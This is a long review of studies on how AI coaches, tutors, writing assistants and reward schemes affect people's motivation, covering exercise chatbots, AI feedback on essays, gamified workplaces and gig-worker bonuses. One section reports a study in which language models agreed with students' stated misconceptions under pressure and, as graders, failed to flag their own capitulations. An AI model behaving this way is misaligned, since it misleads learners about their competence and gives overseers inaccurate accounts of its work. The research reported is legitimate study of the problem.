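Participants already owned Apple Watches, so the researchers could compare the study period with the three months before it. The share of people who got the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week rose from 31% to 74% with Beebo and from 41% to 71% without it. Steps, distance, exercise time and energy burned all increased reliably across the two groups, with effect sizes between 0.59 and 0.75.

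These increases may not be due to the app, because every group used an app. The participants were volunteers who wanted to exercise more, and they earned between $126 and $250 depending on how many surveys they completed. The study ran in May and June, when better weather may have helped. Only two of the 56 people who enrolled dropped out, both in the first week, and the pay probably also helped keep the others in the study.

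Jörke and colleagues found no reliable difference in activity between the groups. Their statistical model estimates how much more daily steps had risen in the Beebo group than in the other group by week w of the study:

difference = −692 + 229w

The formula gives 463 fewer steps with Beebo in the first week and 224 more in the fourth, or about 120 fewer on average. Neither number in the formula is statistically distinguishable from zero, so this pattern could easily be due to chance. A coach that started slowly but kept people going would also produce it.

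The study was too small to settle the question. With 27 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.76, by the power formula used earlier for the laboratory experiments. The paper's own calculation gives 0.78. Few coaching apps have effects that large. In Stanford HAI's *An AI Health Coach Could Change Your Mindset* (2026), James Landay, one of the researchers, also says that the garden and planning tools made the simpler app hard to outperform.

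### Beliefs and enjoyment

The table shows how people's attitudes changed over the four weeks, on scales from 1 to 5. The effect size, calculated here from the paper's figures, is the difference between the two groups' changes divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

| Measure | Change with Beebo | Change without Beebo | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one's current activity is good for one's health | +1.21 | +0.76 | +0.54 |
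| Satisfaction with one's activity | +1.41 | +1.02 | +0.41 |
| Enjoyment of exercise | +0.33 | +0.22 | +0.23 |
| Confidence in one's ability to exercise regularly | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Intention to do more exercise | −0.08 | +0.04 | −0.12 |
| Motivation to live more healthily | +0.04 | +0.36 | −0.44 |

Jörke and colleagues ran no significance tests on the survey results because they had asked so many questions that some differences would appear by chance. With groups of this size, the margin of error on each effect size is about ±0.5, so the change in beliefs about health is borderline even before accounting for the number of questions.

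The paper reports greater enjoyment with Beebo, but its survey evidence for this is weak. The margin of error on the enjoyment scale runs from about −0.3 to +0.8, which includes zero. On a separate weekly question about whether exercise was boring or fun, the group without Beebo improved slightly more (+0.22 compared with +0.18). The interviews are more favourable. One participant went from thinking "working out sucks" to looking forward to it. The team found that participants described such changes in more detail if they had Beebo, but the people with Beebo had also spent a month being asked to talk about their reasons.

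The last two rows of the table could mean that Beebo weakened people's motivation, but a more innocent explanation is that the Beebo group started higher on both questions and had less room to rise. Someone who has just doubled her exercise may also see less need to add more, as may someone who believes her current activity is good enough. Beebo taught one woman that digging in her garden counts as exercise, which is true and encouraging but could also leave her content to do no more than that.

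The evidence on autonomy is mostly encouraging. People with Beebo felt much more strongly than people without it that the app had asked their opinion (4.81 out of 5 after the study, compared with 3.46), and several said in interviews that they hadn't felt pressured or guilty. But they reported more unwanted advice at the end than at the start. Many began giving one-word answers as the questions became repetitive, and Jörke and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order of topics meant Beebo steered the conversation. The surveys didn't include a standard measure of autonomy, such as how much pressure people felt to exercise.

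The comparison app had no chatbot, so an older chatbot with scripted replies might have produced the same changes. The study can't separate the effect of motivational interviewing from the effect of having something friendly to talk to.

### Liking the chatbot or liking exercise

People with Beebo spent 5.6 times as long in the app as people without it, but they didn't exercise more. This suggests that time in the app is not a good measure of motivation to exercise. They spent some of the extra time reading and typing messages. They also spent longer on every other screen, perhaps because Beebo had written summaries of their plans and data there.

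Some participants came to like the app partly for its conversations. One began each morning with a short chat, and another credited "my little Beebo" with getting her to move more. But participants in both groups mostly said that the plans, reminders and garden had kept them going, and they rarely named Beebo as the most useful feature.

Time in the app also fell quickly, from 428 seconds on the first day to 146 on the last with Beebo, and from 126 to 12 without it. Activity in the Beebo group did not fall as sharply, so people could lose interest in the chatbot without giving up exercise. This is mildly reassuring, but they still had their plans, reminders and garden. Jörke and colleagues stopped measuring when the study ended, so nobody knows whether they kept exercising without the app.

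The chatbot greatly increased the time people spent in Bloom but showed no benefit for step counts, so a company's judgment of it would depend on which of the two it measured. The team warns that making such a coach more like a person could increase engagement but also make users depend on it. Matthew Jörke, who led the project, told Stanford HAI that participants didn't describe Beebo as a best friend. He thinks this may be because it looked like a small animal and had a clear job as a coach.

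### Taking the empathy out

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, tried to isolate the role of empathy in this kind of coaching by building three versions of a WhatsApp coach. They told one not to be empathetic and let another respond in the model's usual manner. The third looked for openings for empathy, such as "I could have done better", and answered them as health professionals had answered similar messages in an earlier study. Each participant switched versions every week for six weeks.

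The study began with 33 people, but 16 left before trying all three versions, and the analysis covers only 13. Participants reported their own steps and rated the other items from 1 to 5.

| Average | No empathy | Usual manner | Added empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per day | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Intention to follow the coach's advice | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Confidence in being able to follow it | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
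| Usefulness of the advice | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants also struggled to tell the versions apart, so the experiment may have compared three quite similar coaches. Li and colleagues put more weight on changes over time. The version with added empathy was linked to a faster rise in people's intention to follow its advice and in their confidence that they could, each by about 0.3 points a month compared with the version without empathy. Both results only just reached significance, and the study tested many outcomes on 13 people.

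Even if the result holds up, someone who becomes more willing to follow a chatbot's advice may be finding her own reasons to exercise or learning to rely on the chatbot. The questionnaire can't be used to distinguish between these, though they would lead to very different behaviour after the coach is gone.

### Coaches compared with people

In a larger randomised trial of 368 adults, an AI-led diabetes prevention programme was noninferior to human coaching, meaning its results were not worse by more than a margin the researchers had chosen in advance. That is a good reason to offer such programmes to people who can't get a human coach. But comparing one coach with another can't show how either affects people's own motivation, because both could strengthen or weaken it by the same amount.

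Long studies of chatbot coaches are still rare. Jörke and colleagues note that most evaluations of language models for health habits used fixed test questions or a single session, and only a few tested a system in people's daily lives. The exception most relevant to crowding out is *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026). Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues recruited 280 students at the University of Lausanne and tracked their steps for three months with an exercise partner and for three months after removing it.

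Every student had a goal of 10,000 steps a day. Some exercised alone, while others shared their progress and chatted with another student or with Alex, an AI partner that appeared as either a human figure or a cyborg. Alex reported its own step counts, which GPT-4o made up to give each student a suitable challenge. Students knew that Alex was an AI, and some found the competition hollow, including one who said that "deep down there's nothing behind it".

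The table shows the estimated change in weekly steps since the start, in what appear to be standard deviations.

| Partner | While the partner was there (November to January) | After the partner was removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Another student | −0.15 | +0.17 |
| AI, as a cyborg | −0.21 | +0.10 |
| AI, as a human figure | −0.21 | +0.02 |

Students with an AI partner lost more steps over the winter and gained fewer afterwards than students who exercised alone. These differences were statistically significant, while those for human partners were not. The paper counts the winter result as partial support for its prediction that partners would increase walking, but the difference was in the opposite direction.

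The gap had already opened while Alex was active, so this may not be crowding out, although it looks like it. With the cyborg, the gap then grew only from 0.10 to 0.12, which suggests that Alex was an ineffective partner from the beginning. With the human figure, it doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, which is harder to explain without some effect of the removal or of the months before it. Dropout could also have distorted the comparison, since only 128 of the 280 students provided step data to the end. When Silacci and colleagues compared actual step levels rather than changes, neither AI group differed significantly from the students who exercised alone.

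Students nevertheless felt closer to Alex than others did to their human partners, so a strong bond with an AI partner evidently doesn't guarantee more exercise. Students with Alex rated the bond at about 4 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 2.6 for those with human partners, who often didn't reply to messages.

These students were also already at least moderately active, whereas Bloom recruited people who exercised too little. If cognitive evaluation theory is right, an AI partner might do more harm to someone who already likes walking than to a beginner. The questionnaires can't test this explanation because they covered how competent the Lausanne students felt and how close they felt to their partner, but not whether they enjoyed walking.

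## Praise and ready answers from AI tutors and assistants

An AI tutor or writing assistant can praise a student's essay, much as Bloom's chatbot praises people who complete their exercise plans. Unlike an exercise coach, it can also write the essay for the student. Neither the praise nor the help involves points or money, but either could change how much the student wants to write the next essay.

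### Praise that tells a student something

In cognitive evaluation theory, informational praise supports interest and controlling praise reduces it. Both rival meta-analyses found that praise raises free-choice activity on average, but this may not hold for praise from AI tutors, because language models tend to praise everything. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) found general praise in all 35 pieces of feedback it analysed, whichever model had written them.

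Praise that a student gets whatever she writes tells her nothing. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that her essay is good, and her teacher praises 90% of good essays and 30% of weak ones. If the teacher praises hers, the chance that it is good becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

With a tutor that praises every essay, both percentages are 100% and the answer stays at 0.5. If the student doesn't know that everyone gets praise, the praise may still encourage her until a teacher gives the essay a poor mark.

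A tutor that always finds something to praise can still give a student useful information through what it praises. "You answered the main objection, which you didn't do last time" tells a student about a specific improvement that she can repeat. According to *The Future of Feedback* (2026), praise can increase motivation when it recognises effort or strategy, which students control, or signals progress. Some of the models in the evaluation gave this kind of praise. For example, one told a student that the learning objectives were clearer than in the previous design.

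Praise for ability is riskier. *The Negative Effect of Ability-Focused Praise on the "Praiser's" Intrinsic Motivation* (Kakinuma, Nishiguti and colleagues, 2020) reports that in most earlier research, telling people they were smart lowered their intrinsic motivation once they failed, possibly because they took the failure as a sign that they weren't smart. According to a lesson for human tutors in *Improving Automated Feedback Systems for Tutor Training in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2025), a phrase like "great job" also loses its meaning when a tutor repeats it.

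Earlier studies summarised in *Two is better than one* found that praise from robots and animated characters improved motivation, although *The Future of Feedback* raises the possibility that people discount praise from a machine altogether.

### Feedback from a model and from a teacher

In *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, Liu and Shi (2026) had 312 undergraduates write an argumentative essay, then gave each student comments from a language model, comments from a teacher, or only a prompt to review their work. Both kinds of comments covered the same criteria at about the same length, and students knew where theirs came from.

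Among the 287 students in the analysis, those who received comments from the AI or the teacher revised their essays better than those who received none (d = 0.60 for the AI and 0.59 for the teacher). Intrinsic motivation, or interest in the task, averaged 4.61 on a scale from 1 to 7 without comments, 4.90 with the AI's and 5.16 with the teacher's. The teacher's comments therefore raised it almost twice as much as the AI's.

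Students also agreed more strongly that someone cared about their writing when the comments came from the teacher, by 0.53 points. Each extra point on that question went with 0.48 points more motivation, so the difference in feeling cared about would correspond to about 0.25 points of motivation (0.53 × 0.48), nearly the whole gap of 0.26. This fits the idea in self-determination theory that people need to feel connected to others. But students answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so we can't tell from these figures which feeling caused the other. One teacher wrote all the human comments, and another might have been less inspiring.

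*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites a study by Meyer and colleagues in which students who got feedback from a language model reported more motivation for future writing tasks than students who got a general instruction to revise (d = 0.36).

These experiments tested whole pieces of feedback, so the benefit could come from the advice rather than the praise. Liu and Shi's students rated their motivation just after reading the comments, and the study ended when they had revised their essays. Although students said they would enjoy such a task again, their revised essays scored about nine points out of 100 lower than their first drafts, perhaps because they were tired and got course credit just for attending.

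### Agreeing with a student who is wrong

Language models also tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested this with 360 misconceptions in six subjects. In each conversation, a simulated student stated a misconception, the model replied, and the student then pressed the model to agree.

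| How the student pressed | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Used advanced jargon that didn't apply | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Cited notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked not to be told she was wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Each model gave way about 14% of the time overall. Both date from late 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

The true rate may have been higher. The two models that wrote the replies also graded them, and GPT-5.2 didn't flag any of its own. Kasneci and Kasneci settled the graders' disagreements themselves, then checked 98 replies on which the graders had agreed and found that 10 had in fact given way. If that share held for all such replies, the overall rate would be about 23%.

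They didn't test the effect on real learners. In Deci's terms, a student who hears that her wrong answer is right gets a false report of her competence, which may keep her interested until an exam contradicts it. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which very agreeable systems reinforced people's misconceptions, often without the people noticing. Harsh correction can also do harm. *The Future of Feedback* describes a study in which negative feedback made students less confident and they didn't use it.

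### From AI help back to working alone

Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues ran four studies of what happens to motivation when AI does much of the work (*Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*, Harvard Business Review, 2025). More than 3,500 people did office tasks such as writing a Facebook post, brainstorming, drafting an email or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some used ChatGPT for a first task and then did a second one alone, while others did both alone (Fortune, 2025).

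People who used AI wrote longer, more analytical performance reviews and warmer emails. When they then did a different task without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. Motivation and boredom stayed fairly steady among people who worked without AI throughout.

The article gives no effect sizes, and a percentage change in a rating depends on where the scale starts. A fall from 5 to 4.45 is 11% on a scale from 1 to 7. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same answers would fall from 4 to 3.45, or 14%. Wu and colleagues also warn that heavy use of AI could lead to disengagement and burnout over time, but an experiment with two short tasks can't test that.

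### Giving up on fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured people's behavior after they lost access to AI. In the first experiment, American adults worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar with every solution preloaded, so they only had to type "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Pay was fixed, wrong answers carried no penalty, and people could skip any problem.

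The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections to the design, and the third used reading comprehension. The table shows results for the last three problems, when nobody had access to AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
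| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with AI could pass by asking it for answers. This removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which left more people who were weak at fractions in the AI group. In the second experiment, they used a pretest taken without AI instead. The effect on solving shrank from d = −0.45 to −0.20, and the difference in skipping (d = 0.10) was no longer statistically significant.

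The difference in skipping was larger in the reading experiment (d = 0.42). Averaging it with the result of the second experiment, weighted by size, gives about 0.17 (95% range 0.03 to 0.31), a small effect that probably isn't zero.

The skip button works somewhat like Deci's free-choice measure, because nobody earned anything extra by continuing. But people also skip problems they don't expect to solve. Someone who had asked for the answer 12 times had practised less, and might have skipped for that reason even if they liked fractions just as much.

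Fixed pay may also have encouraged people to rely on the AI. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) offered writers bonuses for either originality or technical quality. Those competing on originality kept using the AI but copied less of its text. A student with an exam next week also has more reason to practise than someone earning $2.60 for 15 minutes.

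In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mostly used it to get answers. They later skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, attribute the difference to how people used the tool rather than to existing differences between them, because the groups had scored about the same on the pretest.

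That pretest had only three easy problems, though, and another result suggests the opposite. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI later solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Both groups had worked without help, so the people who ignored the AI were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. The same may be true of those who asked only for hints.

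Delaying the answer can also reduce learning. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people got either direct feedback, or encouragement and hints followed by the answer. The second group was more engaged but learned less. The reduced learning was associated with tasks that took them three or more attempts.

### Why motivation might fall without a reward

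None of this is crowding out in the strict sense, because the AI gave people help and nobody rewarded them for using it. The experiments have a removal phase and a comparison group, so they can show a loss of motivation, but its cause may differ from the cause of crowding out.

Wu and colleagues emphasise that people felt less in control of their work while using AI, which should reduce their autonomy. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* similarly warns that a passive role in early creative work can leave people less satisfied. But in Wu's studies, people's sense of control recovered when they went back to working alone, while their motivation fell. If the loss of control were the main cause, motivation should have recovered too.

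The fraction results fit better with the explanation that people lacked successes of their own. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who don't work through problems never learn what they are capable of. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) describes a related argument from self-determination theory, that thinking for oneself meets the need for competence as well as autonomy. The lack of successes is a less convincing explanation for Wu's studies, because the second task was different from the first, and someone who lets ChatGPT write a performance review hasn't missed any practice at brainstorming.

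Contrast with the faster work done with AI could explain both sets of results. If a problem takes ten seconds with AI and two minutes without it, someone who has just done 12 problems with AI may find two minutes tedious, while someone who has worked without it all along would not. Tiredness seemed to explain the dip Goswami found after payments ended, but it is an unlikely cause here because the people with AI had probably worked less hard than the comparison group.

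If contrast is the cause, the effect of a single session should fade as people get used to working alone again. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether it fades. They worry that daily use could keep renewing the contrast, because each quick answer makes unaided work feel slower and the next request for help more tempting. Testing people a day later, after one group had kept using AI and another had not, would help show whether the effect fades and whether continued use renews it.

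### Students who say AI motivates them

Many students report the opposite effect. Fan and Liu (2026), in *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students*, surveyed 915 humanities and social science students in January 2025. About 65% said generative AI had increased their motivation to learn, 22% noticed almost no change, and 13% reported a decline.

AI could well have this effect on a student who is stuck on a theory at midnight, since an explanation may let her carry on when she would otherwise have given up. *Evolution of University Students' AI Dependency and Creativity* proposes that AI increases interest in learning by making tasks easier. The meta-analysis *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* cites mostly positive studies, including one in which Iranian learners of English taught with ChatGPT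 became more motivated than a control group.

Fan and Liu's survey is weak evidence for this because it asked students to judge a change in themselves and had no comparison group. The sample was partly a convenience sample, and 80% of the students were women. About 96% of students also said AI had made them more efficient, and people who are pleased with a tool may credit it with other benefits. But 26% said AI had weakened their independent thinking, so students were willing to report harm when they noticed it.

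Three-quarters of the students used AI to help write coursework. For some of them, being more motivated may mean being more willing to start an essay that AI will partly write. A student could be more motivated when working with AI and more bored when working without it, so the findings of the survey and of Wu's experiments could both be correct.

*Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) reports interviews with students who used an AI tutor for mathematical proofs. Twelve said it helped them engage more deeply with the course, seven said it made no real difference to their enthusiasm, and five said they worried about relying on it.

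### Tutors in schools

School trials of AI tutors mostly measure learning. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes several. In Ghana, two sessions a week with Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, improved pupils' growth in maths scores by about 0.36 standard deviations. In another study, high school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams taken without it, while a version that gave only guidance avoided this harm. These results don't show whether pupils' interest in maths rose or fell.

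Oreopoulos and Low ran their own two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In randomly chosen grades, pupils who were behind in maths practised on the learning website Khan Academy during daily remedial sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and asked guiding questions instead of giving answers. Pupils in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with different maths software.

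The grades of students using Khanmigo rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, founder Sal Khan instead emphasizes the estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation.

Oreopoulos and Low registered two maths tests in advance as their outcomes, so the trial wasn't designed to show whether pupils came to like maths more. Pupils practised for about half an hour a week, but the sessions were compulsory, so practice time doesn't measure voluntary study. Some pupils left the remedial class when their scores improved, and any practice they chose to do afterwards would come closer to a free-choice measure.

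Pupils could choose whether to ask Khanmigo for help, and they rarely did. In the second year, 96% of the 563 pupils with detailed records used it at least once, but the typical pupil wrote to it in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk".

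Pupils who rarely use a tutor may still be keen on maths and prefer to find their own mistakes. But some messages suggest that pupils cared more about the score than the maths. In the researchers' paraphrase, one pupil demanded the answer because "I already got it wrong so theres no point doing it again".

*AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* measured intrinsic motivation in middle-school pupils and found it highest in those who used a virtual laboratory with an AI helper, followed by those who used the laboratory without one. The helper explained procedures and answered questions, but pupils ran the experiments themselves. Like most of the positive results from students, this gain in interest occurred while the AI was part of the lessons.

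Khan Academy says its latest changes to Khanmigo produced a six-percentage-point improvement in how many students learn from each interaction. Khan told Chalkbeat that the Tennessee trial had highlighted "how much motivation matters", and his organisation has since redesigned the website so that Khanmigo starts by itself during practice. Oreopoulos and Low found that a smaller change, opening the chat window by default from 29 January 2026, had no detectable effect on how often pupils wrote to Khanmigo.

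## Rewards that serve an employer's or a platform's aims

Khan Academy and a pupil's parents both want her to get better at maths. Other organisations' aims can differ more from those of the people they reward. A delivery platform wants couriers to work on wet Friday nights, when many would rather be at home, and a language app needs people to subscribe as well as become fluent. Rewards can serve an organisation's aims without reducing anyone's motivation.

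Suppose a woman takes up Spanish to talk to her husband's parents. Her app gives her points for lessons and ranks her in a weekly league. After a year she does three lessons every evening and enjoys them. One Sunday she stays home to defend her league position instead of going to dinner with her in-laws. A researcher who measured her practice time or asked about her interest would find no crowding out. But if she later wishes she had gone, the points have led her away from an aim she endorses, and she has lost some autonomy.

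### Value capture

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen tells a similar story about a relative who went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were behind on their daily goals. Nguyen doubts that the friends, who had a number only for steps, ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

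He calls this value capture and defines it by three conditions. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Her surroundings offer a simplified version of one of them, usually a number. That version, exactly as given, then comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life. His argument that this harms her runs roughly as follows:

1. People live better when they adjust their values to their own circumstances. Nguyen takes this from the philosopher Elijah Millgram. Someone tries out a goal, notices whether life under it is absorbing or tedious, and revises it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs instead, and came home happy.
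2. Large organisations design metrics for a different purpose. They need numbers that staff in many places can collect in the same way and add up, so they leave out whatever depends on local knowledge. The English once measured land in hides, the area needed to support a family, which was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country. Distant officials find acres much easier to manage.
3. The people who use such a metric can't adjust it. A Fitbit owner has no control over how the device counts steps.
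4. So someone who lets a metric take over stops adjusting her values, and they suit her less well than they could.

Nguyen thinks people adopt scores anyway because they are pleasant to live by. Real values conflict and are hard to explain, whereas someone with a score knows what to do next and how well she is doing. He doesn't think scores are always bad. A vaccination campaign needs a shared target, which may be worth the loss of nuance. Someone who uses her step count as a rough guide to health, and would drop it if it made her feel worse, isn't captured.

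The first premise is plausible, but Nguyen supports it mostly with philosophical argument and his own experience of climbing, and he accepts that some climbers flourish using the difficulty scale. The third premise fits a Fitbit better than a conversational coach. Bloom's chatbot accepted digging in the garden as exercise, which a step counter can't do. Nguyen wants people to be able to adapt the goal itself, but most personalised rewards don't allow this. A bandit algorithm, for example, adapts its messages to each person to get the same result from everyone, such as a finished lesson.

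It is also unclear how common value capture is. Nguyen relies on studies of rankings. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder read online discussions among applicants to American law schools and found that once a magazine began ranking the schools, its list came to dominate most applicants' choices. Some applicants had a practical reason to follow the list, because employers look at the rankings too. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that governments became very keen to climb a United Nations ranking of human development that carried no reward. Incentives explain this less easily, although governments may have wanted good publicity. Nobody appears to have counted how many users of fitness or language apps are captured. The Duolingo user who came to see real learning as an obstacle to winning is a single case.

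### When people choose the score

People often adopt a score knowingly and gain from it. Someone who means to exercise but keeps failing to may buy a Fitbit because she expects the number to get her to exercise. If it does, she is doing what she wants on reflection, so the score has increased her autonomy. Nguyen raises this objection to his own argument and gives Duolingo as another example.

He replies that agreeing to a score doesn't make it fit the person who agreed. He compares it to the licence agreement on a new phone, which the owner can accept or refuse but can't edit. If counting steps narrows a woman's idea of exercise, it does so even if she chose to count them. This shows that a voluntary score can do harm, but not that the harm outweighs the benefit. Someone who would otherwise do nothing may still be better off counting steps, even if it narrows their idea of exercise.

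Another possible reply is that she agreed to use a tool but not to what it would do to her aims. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness, then realised years later that they had forgotten that goal. She could guard against this by asking herself every few months whether counting steps has made her feel better. She would then keep much of the motivation without being captured. But a company has little reason to remind her to ask if it earns more when she doesn't.

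Nguyen is undecided about whether value capture reduces autonomy. He argued that it did in an earlier version of his paper, but dropped the argument after reading feminist philosophers on how much even autonomous people take their values from others. He now bases his case on how well people's values suit them.

If autonomy means acting from aims one endorses on reflection, whether capture reduces it depends on how far the capture has gone. Suppose the woman learning Spanish still says that she wants to talk to her in-laws, but judges each evening by her points. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the score has changed how she applies her value but not the value itself. She has lost some autonomy, because on reflection she would see the gap between her aim and how she judges her evenings. Now suppose she has stopped caring about her in-laws and sincerely wants to win the league.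 She endorses that aim, so by this definition she is autonomous, and a questionnaire about pressure would not reveal a problem.

That result may seem too lenient on the app. Under a stricter test, the league would pass only if she would still endorse it after learning how the app had changed her aims and what the company gained from the change. But the friend who talked her into liking jazz could also fail a stricter test, so it would need a way to tell influence from manipulation.

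### A basketball game for salespeople

Employees have less choice than people who buy a Fitbit, because their employer picks the score and they can't uninstall it. In *Mandatory Fun*, Mollick and Rothbard (2013) ran an experiment at a start-up that sold discount deals for local businesses to test what happens when managers impose a game. They emailed 448 salespeople and ran the game for 18 days, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. The study itself covered 242 employees, according to strategy+business' *Forced Fun Is No Fun at All*.

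Professional designers built a basketball game in which salespeople scored for their team by closing deals. A deal with a customer who had contacted the company counted as a layup, and a deal from a cold call counted as a jump shot. Large screens in the office showed the standings, random daily bonuses helped losing teams catch up, and the winners got champagne. A second group saw only a leaderboard, and a third had neither the game nor a leaderboard.

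Mollick and Rothbard also measured consent, or how willingly people embraced the game. Those who embraced it felt better about work, while those who didn't felt worse. Neither group sold more, and the unwilling players sold slightly less.

The game was assigned, but salespeople decided for themselves whether they consented to it. Those who already liked their job or enjoyed competing may have been both more willing to play and more cheerful, regardless of the game's effect. The other groups had no game to accept or reject, so they don't show how similar salespeople would have felt without one. The results also cover mood and sales, not whether anyone's interest in selling changed after the game ended.

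In a follow-up experiment that dealt with part of this problem, about 150 students had to play a game but could choose between two themes, farming and a war of orcs against wizards. The rules and goals were identical. Some students then got the theme they had rejected. Students who got their choice embraced the game more readily, and those who didn't said they paid less attention.

This is better evidence that choice affects consent, but the choice was trivial, since the students couldn't refuse to play or change what earned points. An employer could therefore win people's consent by letting them pick the wizards, while keeping complete control of the target. That choice wouldn't prevent what Nguyen calls value capture.

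The behavior a target rewards can matter more than how people feel about the target. Jesper Juul, a games researcher, told Knowledge at Wharton that before the 2008 financial crisis, mortgage staff earned bonuses for the number of loans they approved, regardless of quality. The bonuses motivated staff to approve loans that a careful lender would have refused, which in the end harmed the banks too.

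### Taking the points away at work

Thom-Santelli, Millen and DiMicco (2012) found that employees contributed less to a company's internal social network after it dropped its points system. Removing any effective incentive would have this result, so the decline isn't evidence of crowding out without a comparison with similar employees who never had points.

The fall doesn't show that the network became less useful either, because some employees had developed strategies for leading the points table, and comments written for points may not help readers. *Removing Gamification* (2021) looked for every study of this kind and found only eight papers from 2012 to 2020, with both positive and negative effects.

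### Weekly targets for drivers

The rewards most likely to affect people's lives are the ones algorithms set for drivers, couriers and warehouse staff. Suppose a driver makes two trips an hour and earns $18 an hour after costs. The platform offers her an extra $60 if she completes 70 trips by midnight on Sunday.

| Trips completed | Hours left to reach 70 | Bonus per remaining hour | Total per remaining hour |
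|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | $6 | $24 |
| 60 | 5 | $12 | $30 |
| 66 | 2 | $30 | $48 |
| 70 | 0 | None | $18 |

The offer becomes more attractive as she gets closer to the target, which is also when she is most tired. An hour's work after the 66th trip is worth twice as much as an hour after the 50th, although the passengers pay the same.

If she wants the money and $48 an hour is worth a late night to her, she is acting on her own aims and the bonus doesn't reduce her autonomy. But suppose she has decided to keep Sunday evenings for her children. An algorithm with a year of her data could learn that she usually stops at 62 trips but stays out if the bonus is set at 70. It would then set the target where reaching it means working on those evenings. Her trip count would rise, and the platform would record her as highly motivated.

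These numbers are invented, and good evidence about real workers is missing. To test the effect directly, researchers could randomly vary drivers' bonuses, ask the drivers how much pressure they feel, then remove the bonuses and measure whether their interest in the job has changed. There appears to be no published trial of this kind on ride-hailing, delivery or warehouse workers, or on office staff scored by AI assistants. The nearest equivalent is the distraction alarm that Wirzberger's team tested, but its users set their own goals, and an employee whose manager could see her focus score might react very differently.

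### Whether people can see it coming

Consent means less if people misjudge what they are agreeing to. In *People's naiveté about how extrinsic rewards influence intrinsic motivation*, Murayama, Kitagami and colleagues (2016) described the 2010 stopwatch experiment to 259 Japanese students and 130 American adults who didn't know the result. They asked each person to predict which players would play more in the free period after the payments had ended, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

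| Prediction | Students who chose it | Average confidence | Adults who chose it | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid players would play more | 56.4% | 6.20 | 68.5% | 7.34 |
| Paid players would play less (the actual result) | 25.5% | 5.38 | 13.8% | 5.94 |
| Little difference | 18.1% | 5.79 | 17.7% | 6.17 |

Only 84 of the 389 people (22%) predicted the result, which is worse than guessing at random among three answers. Those who expected payment to increase later play were more confident than those who were right. Twenty-three of the American adults taught or managed other people, and they showed no sign of predicting better, though 23 is too few to be sure. People who thought they were good at motivating others did no better.

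Murayama and colleagues conclude that people firmly but mistakenly believe that rewards increase interest, and that this helps explain why schools and companies use so many of them. Comparing that belief with the result of one laboratory experiment is a narrow test. In most of the field studies, behaviour after the payments ended was no lower than in the unpaid group, so a person who expected little difference would often have been right. In the gym study, a person who expected the rewards to help would have been right too.

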